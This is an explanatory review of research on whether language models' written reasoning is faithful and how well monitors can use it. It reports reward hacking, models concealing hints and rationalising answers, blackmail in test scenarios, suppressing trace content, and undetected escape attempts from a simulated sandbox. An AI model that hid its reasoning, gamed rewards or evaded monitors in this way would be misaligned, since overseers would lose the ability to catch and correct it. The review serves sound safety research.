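|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

How much the model's answers depended on the trace thus varied widely between tasks, and it did not correspond to how much the trace improved accuracy. On LogiQA, writing a trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have turned nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

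Low scores are harder to interpret. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a trace, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions. The model may have ignored its traces there, or the traces may have led it to answers it would have given anyway.

The study's best-known finding, that larger models write less faithful reasoning, has the same ambiguity. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, larger models also changed their answers less often, and models of every size changed theirs less often on easier sums. But if a model can already do the task without a trace, there are fewer answers for the trace to change. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to know how the model reached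 its answers.

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, so the benefit of the trace did not seem to depend on its exact wording. This may not hold for newer models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) applied seven kinds of edit to the traces of several open reasoning models. The models usually recovered, even from hostile edits, though some of these more than tripled the length of the trace. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy. It made expressions of doubt rarer, and doubt seems to prompt a reasoning model to go back and fix an error.

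### Ignoring, correcting or carrying forward an error

A model can respond to a mistake in its reasoning in two very different ways and still give the same answer. Suppose a model is solving the problem about Leah's chocolates and an experimenter changes its first step to 32 + 42 = 84.

| Response | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the error | 74 - 35 = 39 | 39 |
| Corrects it | Wait, 32 + 42 is 74, so 74 - 35 = 39 | 39 |
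| Carries it forward | 84 - 35 = 49 | 49 |

When the model corrects the error, the trace again explains the answer, and the model has evidently used the faulty step, if only to reject it. If it instead ignores the error, the trace gives the total as 84 but the answer depends on a total of 74, so the model must have got 74 from somewhere other than the written step. A reader who relied on that step would predict the wrong answer.

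Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, counted all three responses in two ordinary chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used only questions from GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In GSM8K they changed a number or an operation. In the other two datasets they inserted a false statement, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku, classified the continuations that simple rules could not.

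| Model and test | Accuracy before selection | Ignored | Corrected | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma, MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma, BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama, MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama, BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
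| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek, MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

Each model carried errors forward most often on the test where it was least accurate. DeepSeek fits this pattern, since it was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K and carried errors forward less often there, though Jia and Mu describe it as a partial exception because of that lower rate on MMLU. Overall, it carried forward far fewer errors than the other two models, which Jia and Mu attribute to reasoning training that taught it to check its work.

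Because GSM8K had received a different kind of edit, they also varied difficulty and edit type separately. Altered numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. False statements did so in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases, respectively. In a statistical model of all the Gemma results, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation.

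Difficulty is less decisive than it looks from that figure. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K and Gemma's on BIG-Bench Hard are nearly equal (55.3% and 57.9%), but Llama carried forward 12.4% of the errors and Gemma 40.9%, so the tasks or the models must differ in something besides difficulty. The comparison between MMLU subjects isolates difficulty better because the format and the edits were the same. Gemma carried forward more errors in harder subjects, such as 53.7% in global facts compared with 7.5% in high-school psychology.

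Two people then read 500 of the continuations. They always agreed on whether the model had carried the error forward, but they disagreed with some of the automatic labels. In a random sample, they put the rate on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, compared with 44% from the labels. The gap arose because the scoring software had marked some correct answers wrong. Their rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, which kept the three benchmarks in the same order but with smaller differences between them.

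The split between ignoring and correcting the error is much less reliable. Claude Haiku classified from 4.0% to 89.2% of Gemma's recoveries as ignoring the error, depending on how Jia and Mu worded its instructions. The human readers agreed best with the labels from the wording that gave 89.2%, so the table probably overstates how often the models corrected themselves.

Ignoring one faulty step does not show that the whole trace is "decorative", as Jia and Mu call it on easy tasks, because the model could still see the question and went on to write the remaining steps. In Leah's case, it could copy 32 and 42 from the question and redo the sum, but still need to write out the subtraction. Comparing the result with the model's answer when it writes no trace would show whether it needed to.

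### Right answers after wrong steps

In the cipher experiments of Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 needed to write out its own steps, even though the steps in the demonstration did not have to be correct.

Even so, the answer did not always follow from those steps. After writing S, T, A and Z, for example, GPT-4 might still answer "stay", because "stay" is a far more likely word than "staz". Prabhakar and colleagues checked both the letters and the final answers for 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings at each of two shifts. The totals below come from their counts.

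| Shift and type of word | All steps correct | Answer correct | Answer correct after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 places, common words | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13 places, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 |
| 4 places, common words | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4 places, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote every letter correctly in its trace equally often for common words and nonsense, but it gave the right answer almost three times as often for common words, so the answer depended only partly on the trace. A trace with one wrong letter out of seven still narrows down the answer, and the model can use its knowledge of English to work out the word. People often use a 13-place shift to hide spoilers online, so GPT-4 may also have learned to decode some words directly.

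### Which sentences settle the answer

Reasoning models write traces of a hundred sentences or more. Researchers have used two methods to measure which sentences matter, and the results seem to conflict. In one, they interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer. In the other, called resampling, they have the model finish the problem many times from the same point.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tried both on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved only some of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. To resample, they had the model continue 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. They counted a sentence as important if the final answers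 differed between the two sets.

Calculations looked most important under forced answers, while under resampling the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. These results can both be right. Once a model has decided to find the total number of chocolates, it will almost always write 32 + 42 = 74. A forced answer improves only after the model has written the sum, whereas resampling measures the effect of the earlier decision that made the sum very likely.

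Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used resampling on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than ten percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare, although nearly every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one. They were also hard to recognise. In one trace, the model questioned in two similar sentences whether it had made an error. The first sentence changed nothing, while the second led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

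Du and colleagues draw a less secure conclusion from how these chances change over a whole trace. When they turned on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's thinking mode, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. But each resampled continuation includes all the remaining reasoning, so a model that reliably solves a problem in 200 steps will have a high chance of success at the first step, even if it could not answer without writing the rest.

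Forced answers are better suited to finding the point where a model no longer needs to write. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three reasoning models. They left out problems on which the trace had not clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually rose in one large jump. In gpt-oss-20b's traces for a set of maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the test, but only 13% to 23% of the way through Gemma 4's.

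To check that the later text mattered less, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition problems:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers before the jump | Answer unchanged, numbers after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that text after the jump has little or no influence, which fits the 95% better than the 72%. The comparison also makes the difference between the two parts look larger than it is. They kept the earlier reasoning when they corrupted the later part, but when they corrupted the earlier part they deleted everything after it, so no later text could repair the damage.

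How soon a model settles on an answer also depends on the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text. On easy factual questions, the classifiers could identify the answer long before it was apparent from the trace. Stopping the trace at that point cut up to 80% of the text at similar accuracy. On difficult science questions it cut up to 30%, because the models took longer to work out the answer.

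*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) examines ten reasoning models and finds that long failed attempts bias later attempts, even after the model has backtracked. Among traces for the same question, shorter ones were more often correct.

### Filler in place of reasoning

Dots in the demonstrations had not helped LaMDA, and Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the generated trace with dots did not help their model either, no matter how many dots they used. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that small models could learn to use filler like this, but only with special training and on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel.

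Later work found that some larger models benefit from filler tokens without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer maths problems immediately, with or without a line of filler that counted from 1 to 300. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, the filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%. Dots, placeholder Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well. The effect goes back at least to Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o and several other models showed no clear gain.

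Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems when it could reason at length, so the improvement from filler was only about 13% of the improvement from written reasoning.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with filler that counted to 100. The results for four of them show how much the effect depends on the model and the task:

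| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% to 57.0% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% to 61.7% | 96.0% to 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% to 32.7% | 70.6% to 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% to 9.7% | 69.6% to 69.2% |

The content of the filler also mattered, which suggests that length was not the only factor. Counting did not help Qwen3-235B here, but some other sequences did. In one setting, its multiplication improved even when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question. The model could not have been working on the problem at those positions, so filler must sometimes help in another way.

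In other cases, models do seem to use the filler to work on the problem. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as what Mozart's age at death plus 93 is. Filler raised accuracy from 54% to about 72% on these questions, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Brauer and colleagues could often read the intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, from the activations at the filler positions. Copying the stored filler activations from one system of equations to another changed the answer in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other problem's answer.

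With filler, the intermediate values in this hidden work followed much the same sequence through the network's layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. Extra length can therefore help some recent models a little, but it does not explain most of what a meaningful trace contributes.

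### Foreign text and missing reasons

Edited traces contain text that the model probably would not have written, and it may respond to that text unusually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this with four reasoning models in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect on the outcome. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. A model that ignores an inserted error may therefore do so because it didn't write the text, and it might not ignore an error of its own.

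Deleting a sentence has a related problem, because the model may express the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Plans took more attempts to remove, and removing them had a larger effect on the model's choice.

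These results suggest that ordinary edits understate how much a model relies on its trace, but Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) argue in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that such edits overstate it. They gave Qwen3-4B chains of facts about invented names and had it write down each link. When they replaced a name in the trace, the answer changed to the one implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. When they left the written name alone and replaced only the activations at that position with those for the other name, the answer changed in the same way in 76.9% of cases.

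Part of the gap may come from failures of the second method, because replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt worked in only 83% of cases, even though the whole chain depended on that fact. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since changing an invented name may readily change what a model writes next, while adding a sentence that interrupts its plan may have less effect.

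Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, also complicate the link between how hard a problem is and how much a model depends on its written steps. Replacing the model's activations worked 68% of the time on chains with two links but only 30% on chains with six, so on this task the weaker model seemed to use those steps less as the problems got harder.

Any edit to a trace can show only whether the answer depends on what the trace contains, and the trace may omit an important influence. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they selected a trace that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the beginning of the trace and had the model finish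 it 100 times.

The model chose the professor's answer more often as they inserted more of the trace, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to reconsider, and "Wait" was 30% less common in the hinted traces. The answers clearly depended on these traces, although a reader would have found no sign of the professor in them.

Such a trace could pass a filler test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies this test to traces that leave out a hint. It replaces each trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer is good evidence that the model used the trace, but the trace may still omit the reason the model leaned towards its original answer.

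## What an overseer can learn from the written reasoning

An overseer would have missed the professor's influence in Macar and colleagues' traces, but the ablation studies can seem to justify a much broader distrust of written reasoning, by an argument in four steps:

1. Demonstrations with invalid reasoning raise accuracy nearly as much as demonstrations with valid reasoning.
2. Validity is therefore not what makes reasoning text helpful.
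3. A model's own trace therefore need not be valid, and the model need not use it.
4. Reading the trace therefore tells an overseer little about what the model did.

### From the prompt to the model's own writing

The first step is true of some models and tasks. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 kept about three quarters of its gain when the plans in its demonstrations made no sense, but lost all of it when the demonstrations contained false sums and wrong answers. Where invalid demonstrations did work, the second step is a fair reading of the result, as long as "reasoning text" means text the experimenter put in the prompt.

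In the third step, the same words refer to text that the model writes. The first two steps don't connect that text to the demonstrations, and the two can differ widely. In Wang and colleagues' results, text-davinci-002 reached nearly all its correct answers through sound steps even after senseless demonstrations. GPT-4 could likewise decode a cipher after a corrupted demonstration, but only if it could write out the letters itself.

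The third step may still be true of particular models. The evidence for it comes from other experiments, such as ones where small models found correct paths after invalid searches or kept their answers when researchers edited their traces. Those results vary widely with the task and the model, so they don't support a general rule either.

The fourth step also has a gap, because a trace can be informative without being valid or necessary. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their scoring. Such a model might well have cheated without writing anything, and its reasoning might have been poor, but a monitor that read those words would have caught it. The case of the professor's hint is the opposite, because the model relied on traces that never mentioned the hint.

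The ablations imply that an orderly-looking trace is weak evidence of sound reasoning, because orderly traces are easy to elicit. A five-word instruction is often enough, and so are demonstrations with absurd logic. PaLM-62B's traces about sports, for example, stayed neat even when their facts were wrong.

As an invented example, suppose that 70% of a model's traces contain sound reasoning, and that 98% of the sound traces and 90% of the unsound ones look orderly. Seeing an orderly trace then raises the probability that its reasoning is sound from 70% to only 72%. If only 10% of unsound traces looked orderly, seeing one would raise it to 96%. An overseer therefore learns much more from checking that 32 + 42 is 74 than from noticing that the trace contains an equation.

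### An explanation or a warning sign

In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to the terms "reasoning trace" and "thinking trace". They argue that these names imply a resemblance to the steps a person would take, which invites users to read the text as showing how the model thinks. They consider the metaphor dangerous because it confuses people about what these models are and how to use them, and because it encourages poor research.

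In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) also argue that current models' reasoning traces can mislead, and that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model.

Korbak and colleagues accept much of this. They write that traces are incomplete and may drift away from ordinary language, and they describe monitoring as an imperfect layer of safety to use alongside others. They argue that the text is worth reading because some misbehaviour shows up in it. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-authored both papers in July 2025. A trace that leaves out what decided the answer fails as an explanation, but it can still be useful to an overseer if warning signs appear in it often enough when something is wrong.

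Kambhampati and colleagues' objection does apply to the weaker claim in one respect. If the words in a trace need not mean what they appear to mean, "Let's hack" need not signal an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues reply that models learn from human writing to use words much as people do, and by default carry this habit into their traces. The small maze models had no such habit because they had never been trained on ordinary text. How long the habit lasts is an open question. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to preserve it, and Korbak and colleagues name further training of this kind as a threat to readable traces.

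They give two reasons why a trace might reveal what a model is doing. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that pass each piece of text through a fixed series of layers. Information flows from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier text to later text. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes something down and reads it again. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the written text, which acts as the model's working memory. If the most serious harms require long planning, some of that planning has to appear in the trace.

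The second reason is propensity. Models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues trust this less, since the tendency can change with training or when a model realizes it is being monitored.

Even the argument from necessity shows only that some information must pass through the text. A reader may be unable to understand that information, and the incriminating part may be somewhere else. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require much reasoning. They warn that for tasks that don't require much, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

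### Whether models mention the hints they use

The best-known tests of what reasoning traces leave out add a hint to a question and check whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Anthropic then counted how often the trace mentioned the hint in cases where it had influenced the answer.

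Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For hints involving unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. Traces that left out the hint were considerably longer on average than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic then tried to improve disclosure by training Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its trace would also reveal more in it. Disclosure rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at disclosure rates of 28% and 20% despite further training.

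In a third experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in over half of the test settings they admitted using the hint less than 2% of the time. In many traces, they argued for the wrong answer instead. Asked what increases the risk of cancer, a model might argue at length for fish without mentioning that a hint had named it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also reports that models systematically underreport hints, based on more than 9,000 test cases with planted hints.

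These results show that an overseer cannot rule out an influence on a model's answer just because the reasoning trace doesn't mention it. They show much less about how often a monitor would miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that none of its questions was hard enough to require written reasoning, and that a model working on a harder task might have to reveal what it was doing.

The paper found that models disclosed hints less often on harder questions. This doesn't necessarily contradict that hope, because the argument from necessity depends on how much work it takes to use the hint. When a hint gives the answer, the model only has to pick the letter it was given, however difficult the chemistry or law behind the question.

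Emmons and colleagues varied whether using a hint required calculation in 2025, and Dhoot later replicated the effect in eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, including wrong ones. When they had to calculate something to use the hint, they wrote the calculation in their traces. This is the best direct support for the view that traces are most informative when a task cannot be done without them, although using a hint that requires calculation is very different from planning sabotage.

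*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) raises a different objection, that the hint test counts incomplete traces as unfaithful. A trace reduces a computation spread across a whole network to linear prose, so it will always omit something. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the written steps contributed to the answer, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who may be looking for the influence that the trace left out.

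The same study finds that models mention hints far more often when they have a larger computation budget for answering, so some omissions may come from too small a budget. That explanation fits poorly with Anthropic's observation that traces omitting the hint were the longer ones, unless those traces were long because the questions were hard.

### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might handle natural influences differently. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unstated influences without planting any. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions in which the second question reversed the first, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?" Exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes", so a model that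 gives both the same answer must get one wrong.

In one pair of questions, the first is whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200. In one of these traces, it wrote that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade someone who saw only that one, but the model could not have applied the same standard in both.

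Models also make ordinary mistakes, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. With each question answered ten times, the model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two. The model had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across all questions of that type. Its accuracy also had to be lower on the question whose correct answer went against this lean. The table gives the share of all pairs that met these conditions for some of the models tested.

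| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure, which amounts to two pairs, comes from a version of Claude that could reason for up to 1,024 tokens. The rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens, because the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer where the version with the lower limit had said it lacked the information.

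Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern post-hoc rationalisation, meaning that the model leans towards an answer and then writes an argument for it. They caution that they have not established which comes first, since a different wording might lead the model to recall different facts, and those facts might then produce the answer. However, they found that a model's activations partly encoded its leaning before it started to reason, and that models sometimes changed a fact, such as a film's release date, in a way that let them give the same answer to both wordings. Even confirming rationalisation would not show that the reasoning is unfaithful, because, as Lanham and colleagues point out, reasoning written after a conclusion can still describe it faithfully.

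The same models score very differently on the two kinds of test. When a hint had influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the trace omitted it 75% of the time, yet only 0.04% of Claude's reversed pairs counted as unfaithful. For R1, the figures were 61% and 0.37%. Neither test gives a general rate of unfaithfulness, because Anthropic counted only answers that a strong, deliberate influence had affected, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted every pair, including the great majority that the model answered consistently.

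An overseer who also asked the reversed question about the salt flat would see the problem at once, though a single trace would give little reason for suspicion. The second part of the same study also suggests that a further query can expose bad reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, models sometimes used a plainly illogical step to reach a correct answer and presented it as proof. When Arcuschin and colleagues showed such a step to the same model in a separate run, the model classified it as illogical.

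### What a monitor can catch

Neither of these tests uses a monitor, but *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, does. It gives a model's trace to a second model, the monitor, and multiplies the share of bad cases that the monitor flags by the share of good cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything, or nothing, scores zero. Plain accuracy can be misleading here. The rule that called every security analysis correct was more accurate than Li, Ma and colleagues' jury, but it would score zero on this measure.

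By this measure, monitors that read traces did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer traces were usually easier to monitor. The study concludes that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. This is better evidence for Korbak and colleagues' position than any ablation of a demonstration could be, because it directly measures whether reading traces helps a monitor. However, it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour the researchers thought to test.

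Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, work out what a trace has to contain for a monitor to benefit from it. They consider some property of a model's output, such as whether its code only works on the tests the model can see. They then compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the trace with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. If X is the prompt, Z the trace and Y the property, the improvement in accuracy, δ, satisfies

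0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the property once the prompt is known. If this quantity is 0.02, reading the trace can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. If it is zero, the trace is no help.

They also split what the trace reveals about the whole output, O, into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first part concerns the property the monitor looks for, and the second concerns everything else about the output. When a model cannot do a task without its trace, the total must be above zero, but all of it could be in the second part. For example, a trace might determine how a program is organised but read the same whether or not the program cheats. Anwar and colleagues therefore call their analysis mixed evidence on the argument from necessity. Useful monitoring requires a trace that affects the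 output, but that isn't enough by itself.

The theory supports the last step of the argument from ablations only for an ideal monitor, which gains nothing from a trace that the model ignores because it already knows exactly how the model responds to every prompt. Suppose a model always cheats on a certain task and always says so in its trace. The ideal monitor can predict the cheating from the prompt alone, but a real overseer, who doesn't know the model's habits, learns about it from the trace.

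Real monitors fall short of an ideal monitor in two ways. They may misunderstand what the trace implies about the output, or they may understand the output but misjudge whether it has the property in question. Anwar and colleagues expect the second error to be more common with current models. The jury used by Li, Ma and colleagues looks like an example of this error, which a better monitor would correct.

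### Models that need to write less

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. But by September, safety researchers believed that OpenAI's new Astra model was doing less of its reasoning in visible text, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The year before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a paper with Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Mills (2026) noted in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models might be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. The loss of monitorability would make any improvement in safety harder to confirm.

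In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's own analysis, published in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities as stand-ins for monitorability, namely how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how well it can control what its trace contains. These correspond roughly to Korbak and colleagues' two reasons. A model that can solve more without written reasoning has less need to write, and one with more control over its trace can override its habit of writing its reasoning out.

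Both abilities are growing. Models that predict ordinary text better after pretraining also reason better without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. Pachocki and colleagues call the two measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

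The link with text prediction is awkward for developers, because better prediction is one of their main goals. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. The post also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends text through the same layers several times. If so, Astra can take more successive steps before it has to write anything, so the argument from necessity applies only to longer chains of reasoning than before.

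On 2 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar findings from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

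This is a far larger change than the few percentage points that filler text had added to Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy a year earlier. It makes the trace optional for a great many tasks that used to require one. Tasks that take a person days are still well beyond the 40-minute mark, so the argument from necessity is weaker, but it still applies to them.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but they struggled to sustain it over traces of tens of thousands of words. The models were following an explicit instruction, and AISI has no figures on how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

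An overseer who cannot rely on traces can still watch what a model does. AISI's definition of monitorability, in its *Technical primer* (2026), covers actions, outputs and any other available evidence. But another AISI experiment suggests that watching actions alone is also becoming less reliable. Models tried to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the version with the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI does not identify, reached 32%.

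The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Anthropic's model, a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, refused to take part. Undetected escapes therefore made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor also caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated series of actions. No monitor in this experiment read the traces, so the experiment cannot show how much they would have helped. It does show why AISI regards their decline as a problem, because monitoring without them is not improving to compensate.

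Outsiders have little information with which to follow these trends. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: how natural their models' traces are, how faithful they are, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much detection improves when monitors read the trace. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had recommended in January that companies develop standards for measuring monitorability and consider the results when building and releasing models (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026).

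### Training traces to be informative

Developers have mostly tried to protect traces by not grading them during training. If training rewards a model for traces that look good, the model may learn to imitate the appearance of good reasoning, a weakness that the ablations also exposed in a different setting. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' traces during reinforcement learning, and after investigating, it concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the incident would otherwise have raised.

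Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that involves no monitor and no judgement of how a trace looks. The model answers the same prompt several times. For each answer, training software compares how probable the answer is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

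log p(answer | its own trace) - log(average of p(answer | each trace))

Suppose there are four traces, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.35), or about 0.83. If all four traces make the answer equally probable, the reward is zero, because nobody could tell which trace led to it. The method also penalises changes in which answers follow a given trace, which discourages the model from raising its reward by giving words a private meaning.

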